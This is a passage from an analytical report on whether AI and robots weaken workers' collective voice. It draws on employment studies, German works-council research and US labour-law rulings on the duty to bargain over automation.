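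Fear could also make unions more attractive. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that those who were more afraid of losing their jobs to robots or AI were more likely to say they intended to join a union. This is the opposite of the Danish result on offshoring. But workers risk nothing by stating an intention, and the same fear makes it harder for them to risk a union campaign.

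### From factory robots to office software

The composition effect may not carry over to AI. Robots mostly took over manual work in large plants, where many people did similar jobs and unions had found it easy to organise. AI can do many office jobs, and American finance and professional services have almost no union members, so job losses there would raise overall union density. Job losses in government offices, where density is high, could lower it, so a forecast depends on how unionised the jobs that AI replaces are.

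Balcázar's explanation could apply beyond robots, because it depends on which workers a technology makes more productive. If AI mainly helps the most skilled employees, they may see less reason to share a pay scale with their colleagues. If it mainly helps beginners, pay could become more equal, and workers might find it easier to agree on a joint contract.

Employers may also adopt AI at a different pace than robots. A factory that installs robots over several years can often reduce its workforce by not replacing people who retire. Existing employees keep their jobs and their union, and the people who lose out are applicants who would otherwise have been hired. AI could follow the same path, and union membership might then look stable for years while fewer young workers were hired. But an employer that can introduce software in weeks has less need to wait for retirements.

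A robot also usually does a limited set of physical tasks, while an AI system may assign work, judge its quality or, in a hospital, rank patients. Workers may want a say over such a system even if it replaces nobody. The statistical studies of robots, like those of trade, didn't measure that kind of worker influence.

The best evidence on workers' say over robots comes from Haapanala and colleagues' case studies of Germany, Finland and the United States. All three countries automated heavily, but the researchers conclude that union members had more say over the introduction of robots in Germany and Finland. Even in Germany, though, they found that employers had more power than workers, because works councils generally had no right of co-determination over the decision to introduce new technology.

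## Which jobs AI replaces and how much say their holders have

By mid-2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States, but young people were finding it harder to get into some kinds of office work. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026.

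They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could speed up. In their main measure, a task counts fully if GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would need additional software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, would score 0.5. Bookkeepers, receptionists and bank tellers rank high, while construction workers rank low.

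Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. The young make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

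### Fewer openings, not more dismissals

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than because more young workers left or lost those jobs. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The type of AI use also mattered. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its AI model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the share of use that was of the first kind. Where people mostly used AI as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

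Few people say they have lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost one since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance. But workers don't always know why they lost a job, and they can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were laid off at higher rates.

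Workers have much more say when employers cut jobs by dismissing staff than when they stop hiring. A union can fight a dismissal, and the dismissed worker's colleagues may be willing to strike, but applicants have no grievance procedure and no vote in a union election. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, an employer can replace a large share of its labour over ten years without confronting the workers who have a say.

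It is less clear whether the threat of replacement has already weakened the bargaining power of workers who kept their jobs. Base pay grew at about the same rate in exposed and other occupations. Among people who stayed with one employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, which fits bargaining theory. But starting pay for older recruits grew slightly faster in those jobs. The payroll records also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

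### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for either, or leaving out technology firms, changed the estimates little. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation had degrees made a bigger difference. It reduced the fall in employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but the adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what graduates learned at university.

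The pandemic complicates the timing. Occupations exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, because office staff could work from home, and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 or so points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after exposed jobs had returned to their usual position, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

A more serious problem is that national surveys show a smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 13 points in the payroll sample but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration in a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). American unions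 have many of their members in those sectors, so the payroll study is least reliable for the jobs that matter most to unions.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. They compared young workers' employment in exposed industries with that in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16% by the end of 2025. In a separate household survey by occupation, the gap was about 12%, but it shrank to 2% when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

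They also found that the same measure fell by about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI existed, so AI isn't necessary to explain a gap of this size. But in those years employers were also cutting older workers in exposed industries, and this time they weren't. The recent fall was also unusually large for a period without a recession.

Studies of firms that adopt AI disagree about how it affects jobs. Meng and Chen cite one American study in which adopters slowed their hiring of junior staff and another in which firms that adopted GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, hired more entry-level software engineers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and staff had taken on new tasks such as checking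 AI output. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Their data end before much of the American gap opened, and an average for all workers could miss a loss among the youngest.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among new American graduates was no higher than usual for the season in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. This was true even when the count included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching or hadn't started. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a restaurant is employed, but not in the exposed occupation.

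AI has probably contributed to the gap, because the gap grew for years after the other shocks had faded and was largest where people used AI to automate tasks. But 19% looks too high for the country as a whole. The figure also covers a few years of early adoption, when AI models were improving enormously, so a small effect to date is weak evidence of what employers will be able to do next.

Exposure scores can't establish which jobs AI will replace. The main score rates what work a 2023 model could speed up. It doesn't measure whether an employer will use the time saved to cut staff or to take on more work, or whether the law requires a person to do the job. Surveys of AI use are more direct, but they can miss AI that employers deploy without their staff using a chatbot. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which a left-leaning advocacy group commissioned, covered 1,533 Americans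 in or close to the labour force. Of those with jobs, 29% used AI at work at least a few times a week and 36% never did.

### Exposed jobs with few union members

In the United States, many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in industries where few workers belong to unions. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called this the "Great Mismatch" in 2024. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) lists legal services, finance and office administration among the sectors that are highly exposed and barely unionised. In 2025, about 1% of workers in finance and in professional and technical services were union members, compared with roughly a third in government and in teaching and library jobs.

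The composition effect that robots had in Europe therefore can't happen in American finance. In an economy with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in unions, density would rise from 10% to 10.2% if AI eliminated 20 jobs at banks with no union members, but fall to 9.5% if the 20 jobs were in government offices where a third of employees are members. A rise in density would therefore be poor evidence that workers were keeping their say over AI.

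Workers without a union, such as bank analysts and software developers, can still lose influence. Their employers have listened to them mainly because they could leave and were expensive to replace, much as Freeman and Medoff described. A developer who objects to releasing an unsafe product has less leverage if no other company is hiring. In the payroll data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for all age groups, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that aren't. Workers' chances of finding another job can therefore get worse while employment holds up, and union statistics don't measure that change.

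Some office workers exposed to AI do have a union. Local 34-UNITE HERE's *Artificial University* describes the union's 3,933 clerical and technical members at Yale University, where management has spent heavily on AI. Tamera Sternberger used to draft and revise fundraising emails over several weeks. Her managers now produce nearly all of them with AI, and she organises logistics for student events instead. The union calls the wider pattern "passive automation", in which someone quits or retires, AI takes over part of their work, and the university doesn't fill the post. The union says its membership has started to shrink fast, and that Yale broke a legal duty to involve staff in the rollout.

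This is one side's account of a dispute, published as the union prepares to negotiate a new contract. Yale may have left posts vacant to save money, regardless of AI. In a survey of members in March 2025, 29% of the 2,455 who replied said their department used AI or automation. Still, the case shows how a union could protect every current member and end up with half as many members. As it shrank, its strikes would do less damage and its contract would cover less of the university's work.

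Meng and Chen found tentative evidence of the same pattern in national data. Young workers' relative decline in exposed jobs was about 6 percentage points larger where union density was above the median. Employers who can't easily dismiss union members may hire fewer people instead. But Meng and Chen added the union density comparison after seeing their main results, and they don't attribute the difference to bargaining. They also found no difference between right-to-work states, where unions are usually weaker, and other states.

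AI may also create union jobs, because data centres need power lines and wiring. Mills Rodrigo (2025) reports in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that the head of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers sees a historic opportunity for the union to grow. New members among electricians could keep national union density steady while clerical unions shrink, but they would have no particular say over the AI systems in the data centres they wire.

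### The say workers want and the say they have

In a national survey in 2017, well before ChatGPT, Thomas Kochan and other researchers asked American workers how much influence they ought to have over a range of issues at work and how much they had. Workers reported having substantially less than they thought they should, a difference the researchers called the voice gap. In early 2022, the OECD surveyed workers and employers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions. Consultation may have improved the way employers used AI, or good employers may be more likely to consult workers.

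Consultation often comes too late to change much. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed British call centres in telecoms and finance, where 81.3% of respondents said their employer constantly recorded their voice. Software typically also rates the emotional tone of the calls. Union representatives reported that these ratings can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%, yet workers can't see the criteria. Employers often consulted the representatives only after deciding to adopt the system. Workers felt less negative about it where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it, though this gave them no say over whether the system was used.

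The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, ran a US poll with the firm David Binder Research in May 2026. According to the federation's *New Polling*, only 7% of people with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, while 70% said it hadn't. The federation doesn't state who paid for the poll, but it used the results to promote its own programme on AI. The 70% doesn't measure secret surveillance, because an employer that doesn't monitor its staff with AI has nothing to disclose.

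In the same poll, 95% supported a rule to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting individual workers' employment, as worded in People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. Such a rule doesn't require giving workers a say. A manager could follow it by signing a dismissal letter for a nurse on software's recommendation, without consulting the nurse. A separate poll asked voters more directly about worker voice, and 72% wanted workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. Neither question mentioned a trade-off, and people might answer differently if a veto over AI meant the kind of pay cut that bargaining theory predicts.

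Workers look freer in the Ipsos poll. Of those who used AI at work at least a few times a month, 51% did so mostly or only by choice and 14% mostly or only because their employer required it. The rest cited both reasons. But choosing to ask a chatbot for help is different from influencing the system that scores your calls. Nurses seem aware of that difference. The Roosevelt Institute reports that in a 2024 National Nurses United survey of over 2,300 nurses, more than 60% didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A union's survey may attract the most worried nurses, so the exact share is unreliable.

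Even unionised workers may not have protection that matches the risk they face. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed unionised Americans about contract clauses on automated management and surveillance. Workers reported the most surveillance in different sectors from those where they reported many such clauses, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*.

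### Fear of AI and interest in unions

Employers expect AI to help unions recruit. *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready* (Colletta, 2026) reports that research by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, found growing interest in unions in response to AI. Littler sells advice to companies facing union campaigns, so it has reason to stress the danger. Golin and Rauh's survey also links fear of automation to wanting a union, but this is only a correlation, and people who already distrust their employer may be more inclined to both.

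Voters also trust unions on AI more than they trust either party or employers. In the AFL-CIO poll, 38% rated unions positively on AI, compared with 17% for the Democrats, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers. But people can trust unions to deal with AI without wanting to start one at their own workplace, and those who see AI as a danger mainly to other people have little reason to risk a union campaign over it. In the Ipsos poll, 67% thought AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, while only 6% expected it to replace their own job.

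Fear can also discourage workers from organising, as it seems to have done in regions exposed to Chinese imports. In the earlier example of a worker earning $20 an hour, a union campaign was worth 70 cents an hour given an 80% chance of keeping the job. If AI makes the employer more willing to replace workers who organise, and that chance falls to 70%, the campaign costs the worker 20 cents an hour. But if the union could also win a limit on AI that the worker values at $1 an hour, the campaign would be worth 50 cents an hour even at the greater risk. Whether fear of AI helps unions therefore depends partly on whether workers believe a union could limit how employers use it.

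Polls are a poor guide to which effect is stronger, because workers can say they would vote for a union without having to act on it. In Kochan's 2017 survey, nearly half of non-union workers said they would, but eight years later only 5.9% of private-sector workers were union members. Researchers could instead tell a random half of a group of non-union workers how much of their job AI can already do, then count how many in each half sign a union card.

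## Studies of workplaces with works councils and strong unions

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The council may not call a strike, and its powers come from the Works Constitution Act. Germany is therefore a good place to test whether the law can preserve workers' influence once machines can do their jobs.

Many German workers have no works council, because employees have to initiate one. In 2015, 41% of workers had a council, according to *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). The share ranged from 9% in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500.

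### What a works council can stop

Suppose a German insurer with 200 claims handlers wants AI software that drafts claims decisions, and expects to need 40 fewer people. It must inform the works council during planning and discuss with it how the software will change people's work. The INCODING project's *Case studies report*, part of a European study of algorithms in management, notes that the council's right to information applies without restriction when employers use AI to automate personnel management.

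A 2021 reform gave councils a stronger role in the use of AI, as the INCODING project also notes. Councils normally have to show that they need an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. They no longer have to show this when they must assess an AI system, although they and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee.

If the software records how many claims each person handles, the insurer also needs the council's consent. When the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision binds both. A council can therefore hold out for limits on what the software records and who sees it, but it can't be sure of keeping the software out. Some uses of AI don't require consent. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT, because the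 staff used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they typed.

The council has the least power over the 40 jobs. The insurer must negotiate with it over cuts of this size, but nobody can force the insurer to drop them. The council can usually enforce a social plan, which compensates the people who lose their jobs, for example with severance pay.

The insurer must also hear the council's views before each dismissal. The council can object if, for instance, the worker could do another job at the company after reasonable retraining. The employer can still give notice, so Findeisen and colleagues go too far in describing the objection as a veto that only a labour court can overrule. But a worker who goes to court after the council objects can normally stay in the job until the case ends, and the prospect of delay, lawsuits and severance pay gives employers a reason to retrain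 people or wait for them to retire.

### Robots in plants with and without a council

Findeisen and colleagues measured how much these rights help workers when a factory automates. They linked a survey of German workplaces to official records of employees' careers and identified plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each production worker at these plants with a worker at a plant without robots who was similar in pay, experience, occupation, industry and other characteristics. In each pair, either both plants had a works council or neither did. The sample included 17,721 workers in 718 plants, all with at least two years at their plant.

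After robots arrived, workers in plants with a works council were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer than similar workers in plants without robots. Robots had no such effect in plants without a council. The difference is large, given that on average about 12% of these workers left their plant within three years.

Workers aged 55 and over gained most from having a council. Without one, robots lowered their chance of having any job three years later by about 3 percentage points, while younger workers who left their plant soon found other work. A council offset about 2 of those 3 points. Councils also protected the pay of workers in routine manual jobs. After robots arrived, these workers lost pay at plants without a council but not at plants with one, a difference of about 3.5%. Councils don't negotiate wages, but they have a say in each worker's pay grade.

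Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, and they may treat their staff better for reasons other than the council. The result held when Findeisen and colleagues allowed for different trends in larger and smaller plants, but councils were not randomly assigned. They also calculated their margins of error as if each pair of workers were independent, although everyone in a plant shares the same robots and council, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

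### When workers are cheap to replace

Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils kept more people in their jobs only in the quarter of plants where replacements were easiest to find. They measured this by comparing the number of vacancies with the number of job seekers in each plant's area, in the occupations the plant employed. When they split the plants in half instead, the effect was still visible but weaker. These results are evidence against the idea that legal rights work only alongside economic leverage, because councils would then have protected workers best where employers struggled to hire. An employer that is short of applicants tries to keep its staff anyway, so a council makes little difference.

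This strongly supports statutory rights, because the council mattered most where workers had the least leverage. It also fits the conditional version of the prediction.

However, the study measured how easily a plant could replace one worker with another, not how cheaply a machine could do the job, and these plants still needed people. Total employment changed similarly in plants with and without a council, but those with one hired fewer newcomers, so councils mainly affected who held the jobs.

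That difference could be decisive for AI, because making dismissals slow and expensive protects workers well against a slightly cheaper replacement but poorly against a much cheaper one. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer €50,000 a year and a new recruit would cost €46,000. If dismissing the handler costs €10,000 in severance pay and delay, the insurer needs two and a half years to earn that back, and will probably keep the handler. If AI can do the work for €10,000 a year, the insurer earns it back in three months.

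AI could still make councils more valuable to existing staff for a while. If employers first respond to AI by hiring less, as they seem to have done with young office workers in the United States, more people will compete for each vacancy. German councils made the most difference under those conditions.

### More technology, on different terms

German plants with a works council were about as likely to use robots as plants without one, and had about as many per worker. But the share of their robots that worked behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are usually larger and more productive than those that work alongside people.

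Among plants that installed robots, those with a works council were about 12% more productive before installation than those without one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards the gap was about 30%. Plants with a council also trained a larger share of their workers. That difference rose from 5 percentage points to about 15 while the robots were being installed, then fell back to 7.

Findeisen and colleagues explain this by the cost of replacing people. If a council makes replacing workers expensive, the employer will buy a robot only if it saves a lot of money. The council would then influence which robots are deployed, even though it has no right to choose the equipment. But the comparison of equipment covers only 187 plants, and the researchers don't claim that councils caused the differences. A well-run company may simply have both a council and better robots.

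Evidence from other countries also suggests that workers' representatives rarely block technology. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) compared more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Those with a union, a works council or a similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than comparable workplaces without one, and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics. The link was no stronger where there had been strikes, so employers don't seem to have bought robots to weaken militant staff. It lost statistical significance after controlling for employees' influence over training, working hours and the organisation of work. Representatives may therefore make new technology easier to introduce by helping to arrange these changes.

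An Italian rule that gives employees the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees allows a better test of cause and effect. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) compared firms just above and just below that size. They estimate that having such a body made firms 6 percentage points more likely to acquire advanced digital tools, but they found no significant effect on robots and no sign of changes in employment. The results vary with the method, and protection against dismissal has also differed between firms above and below 15 employees, so the effects of the two rules are hard to separate.

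They also cite a German study by Genz and colleagues (2019) that found the opposite. In that study, works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Together, these studies are stronger evidence that representation doesn't generally prevent automation than that representation encourages automation.

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) finds that even software that monitors staff is more common where workers have representatives. This is surprising, because works councils in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands have to approve such software. The paper suggests that staff resent monitoring less when somebody can police how the employer uses the data, which makes the software more useful to the employer. The survey recorded only whether a workplace used data analytics to monitor performance. It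 did not record whether the employer used the results to plan training or to choose whom to dismiss, which may be what the representatives negotiated.

### Agreements in call centres

Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023), in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, compared call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Both companies used software to monitor staff remotely and manage their workloads. In both countries, workers' representatives acted to protect employees' privacy and discretion over how they did their jobs. They drew on different sources of power, including co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between unions and management. Workers' representatives may therefore be able to influence such systems without a right of consent like Germany's.

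Equitable Growth describes further cases from research by Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser, who works for an American union, the Communications Workers of America. A German telecoms union negotiated agreements that restrict managers' access to individual workers' performance data and provide for consultation before the company buys new AI technology. In the United States, Geiser's union negotiated a contract that requires the employer to use AI monitoring primarily for training.

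These agreements limit what the employer can do with its software, as well as compensating workers for its effects. Representatives in the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi surveyed had less chance to win such limits because they were often consulted too late.

But we can't infer from a few successful negotiations how common such terms are, or how well employers keep to them. Many telecoms companies are former state monopolies with stronger unions than most private service companies have. The restrictions also concern monitoring and the use of data, where German councils have their strongest rights. An employer can accept all of these restrictions and still need fewer workers to answer calls.

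### Who is left out

The German telecoms agreements also require the company to use automation to reduce subcontracting before it affects the company's own employees. This protects the workers the union represents by shifting job losses to subcontractors' employees, who have no vote in the company's works council elections. A subcontractor's call handler could therefore lose a job because of an agreement that counts as a success for worker voice.

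Young people may lose out in a similar way. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), in *Robots and Unions*, studied 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. On average, the share of workers employed in industry rose as a country installed more robots. But in highly unionised countries, that share fell among people under 35 and those with little education, changed little among older workers and rose among graduates. When the number of robots grew quickly, the predicted share of under-35s working in industry was almost twice as high where unions were weak as where they were strong.

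The same study's findings are less bleak for people with little education. The share of them working in industry started at 21% in countries with strong unions and 16% in countries with weak ones, and ended up at 18 or 19% in both. As robots spread, their unemployment rate fell in countries with weak unions and stayed flat in those with strong ones. But the lowest rate in countries with weak unions was still about the same as the highest rate in countries with strong unions. Countries with strong unions also have different schools and welfare systems, so the study can't establish that the unions themselves kept young people out.

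Unions seem to do more for people at risk of insecure work. In *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024) studied 13 EU countries from 2006 to 2018. They counted people who had a fixed-term contract but wanted a permanent one, worked part-time but wanted a full-time job, or wanted more hours. Robots increased the share of workers in these situations, mainly through fixed-term contracts, but the increase was smaller in groups with more union members. Their main estimates imply that the effect disappears where about 21% of a group belongs to a union.

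This needn't contradict the finding about young people. Lewandowski and Szymczak measured union membership separately in each country for 30 groups defined by age, sex and education. If protection depends on a group's own membership, older workers can benefit without younger ones benefiting, since younger workers are usually less likely to be members.

Strict laws on dismissals and temporary contracts, however, made no detectable difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German evidence that legal rights can protect workers, because those laws protect people individually and don't give them a body that can negotiate. The test was also weak, because it relied on a single score for each of 12 countries.

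The effects were small. Lewandowski and Szymczak attribute 1 to 2 points of insecure employment to robots in their summary, but their detailed country estimates range from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of just over 0.6. They found no robust effect of software and databases, the closest thing to AI in their data.

*Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) examines whether unions change the effects of robots, using a much larger sample of 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries. It measures union strength by both density and bargaining coverage, which differ widely in countries such as France. Its data also end in 2018, before employers could use AI for much office work.

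In these studies, representation most helped people who already had a job and a vote. A German works council can object to a proposed hire, but it can't make the employer create a job.

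## What the law requires employers to negotiate

American workers have no right to elect a works council, so they depend on a union for almost any legal say over AI. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", and Congress deliberately left that phrase undefined. How far the phrase covers a decision to use AI depends on four rulings from before 1992, which concerned a factory's maintenance crew, workers at a nursing home, a lift maker's research staff and a slaughterhouse.

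### Closing, contracting out and moving work

In July 1959, four days before their union contract expired, Fibreboard told the union of its maintenance workers in Emeryville, California, that a contractor would take over their work. The company expected to save about $225,000 a year and called further negotiation "pointless". The Supreme Court ruled in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964) that the company should have bargained over the decision. The Court noted that the contractor's staff did the same work in the same plant, that the change required no capital investment, and that the company wanted to cut labour costs, which unions and employers often negotiate. It upheld an order to rehire the workers with back pay.

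The ruling covered only replacing employees with a contractor's employees who do the same work under similar conditions. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for three of the eight justices who took part, wanted to keep it that narrow. He thought an employer should not have to bargain over whether to invest in "labor-saving machinery", because such decisions "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control". His opinion wasn't binding, but the Court relied on it in its next major case.

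First National Maintenance employed about 35 people at a nursing home in Brooklyn. In 1977, after failing to get its weekly fee raised from $250 to $500, the company gave up the contract, dismissed the workers with three days' notice and refused to bargain with the union they had recently elected. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the company didn't have to bargain over its decision to end the contract. The Court said employers need not negotiate over matters such as advertising, product design and finance, but must negotiate over work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs. When a decision eliminates jobs but is mainly about whether an operation is profitable, employers must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

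Under that test, the company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. It still had to bargain over the effects, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", and it eventually agreed to severance pay. The Court said it was not deciding whether employers must bargain over automation.

In 1984 the National Labor Relations Board applied this ruling to Otis Elevator, which had ended some of its research and moved the rest to a new central site. All four members who heard the case agreed that Otis had no duty to bargain over the decision, but for three different reasons. Two asked whether the decision was based on labour costs or on a change in the nature of the business. Another asked whether something the union controlled had mattered to the employer's decision, and then weighed the benefit of bargaining against its burden. The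 fourth would have required bargaining whenever union concessions might have changed the employer's mind, even if labour costs weren't the problem. For seven years, the Board avoided choosing among the three approaches and ruled only where they all gave the same answer.

The National Labor Relations Board finally chose a single test in *Dubuque Packing Co* (1991). The company slaughtered pigs in Dubuque, Iowa, and was losing money. In 1980 its workers made concessions worth about $5 million a year in return for a promise that it wouldn't seek more, but it asked again within months. The union wanted to see the company's accounts first, the company refused, and the workers voted down a wage freeze. In October 1981 the company moved the work to Illinois, eliminating about 530 jobs.

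Under the Board's test, an employer must normally bargain before it moves union members' work elsewhere without a basic change in its operations. It doesn't have to bargain if it shows that it changed the scope and direction of the business, that the work at the new site is significantly different, that labour costs weren't a factor, or that the union couldn't have offered enough to change the decision. In the Board's example of the last exception, moving saves $10.5 million on equipment and environmental controls, while the entire workforce costs $10 million. Even if the employees worked for nothing, staying would cost more than moving. Dubuque Packing had no such defence and lost its case.

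The Board limited this test to relocations, just as the Supreme Court had limited its rulings to one kind of contracting out and to partial closures. None of the four rulings decides whether an employer must bargain before automating a job.

### An AI agent that replaces a claims department

Suppose an American insurer has 200 unionised claims handlers who cost it $16 million a year, and it wants to buy an AI agent from a software company that can do all their work. Whether the insurer must bargain with their union over the purchase depends on which of the earlier cases a court thinks this one resembles.

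The union would say that the agent is a contractor, because the insurer still needs somebody to settle claims, is paying an outside company to do it, and wants to cut labour costs. If the insurer pays by subscription, it may not have to invest much capital either. This argument would help the union because an employer that simply replaces its workers with a contractor's has to bargain however large the saving. KMM's *Labor Relations* (1992), a law firm's newsletter, describes a concrete company that contracted out work and argued, citing the slaughterhouse case, that no union concession could have changed its decision. The Board rejected that defence.

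The insurer would argue that it has bought a machine. The *Fibreboard* ruling refers to a contractor's employees working under similar conditions, and an AI agent has no conditions of employment. If a court followed Stewart, the insurer wouldn't have to discuss the purchase.

A court might instead apply the relocation test, since in both cases the work continues and only where or how it is done changes. The result would depend on the price of AI. If the agent cost $14 million a year, the handlers could match it with a 12.5% pay cut, and the insurer would have to bargain. If it cost $4 million, they would need to take a 75% cut. The insurer could argue that no union would offer that, and it would probably win. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the test in *United Food and Commercial Workers International Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (1993) and read it as excusing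 employers whose union could not or would not offer enough.

The relocation test is the clearest support in American law for the prediction that workers will lose their say as AI improves. It gives workers a right to negotiate only while they can still compete with the alternative, so the right can't preserve their influence once they have lost that leverage.

The insurer would therefore most likely have to engage in effects bargaining, which covers severance pay, transfers, retraining and timing. The union is supposed to get a chance to bargain while the company still relies on the union's members. But an insurer can run an AI agent alongside its staff for months before announcing anything, and by the time of the announcement it may no longer need them.

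### An AI tool that scores staff

The union has a stronger case if the insurer keeps its handlers and buys software that scores their work. The Supreme Court has said employers must bargain over production quotas and work rules, and a score that affects pay or discipline works like both. In 1997, the NLRB also held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain before installing hidden cameras at work. The insurer would probably have to negotiate over whether to use the tool, what it measures and who sees the results.

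This right lets the union bargain over the decision itself but not veto it, because the insurer can still impose its last offer at an impasse. The Supreme Court noted that an employer who rejects a union's position then risks a strike, so the value of the right depends on how much a strike would hurt the employer.

As in Germany, workers have more legal influence over software that monitors them than over software that replaces them. But claims handlers who object to having software score their work know that the insurer could buy an AI agent to replace them instead.

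### What the union gets to know and what it has signed away

An employer that must negotiate a subject must also give the union the information needed to understand the problem. The handlers' union could ask what the scoring tool measures and how the insurer will use the scores, but it may not get everything. In 1979, the Supreme Court let the utility Detroit Edison withhold aptitude test questions from a union because a leak would have ruined the test. A software vendor could make a similar argument about its scoring method.

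The rule works badly when it isn't settled whether the employer must bargain. *Is the Board Ready to Move on Relocation Decisions* (2011), a post on the management lawyers' blog Labor Relations Update, describes how the telephone company Embarq moved a call centre out of Las Vegas. The Board found that Embarq didn't have to bargain over the move and so didn't have to supply information about it. The Board's chairman, Wilma Liebman, agreed with the result but called the rule an anomaly. A union has a right to know the employer's costs only if its concessions would have made a difference, but it can't show that without knowing the costs. The claims handlers would be in the same position if the insurer kept the price of the AI agent secret.

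A union can also agree in its contract to give up its right to bargain over certain decisions. Most contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that employers now want these clauses to cover technology. Adam Forman, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that even with such a clause, employers have to notify the union and discuss the effects on the workforce.

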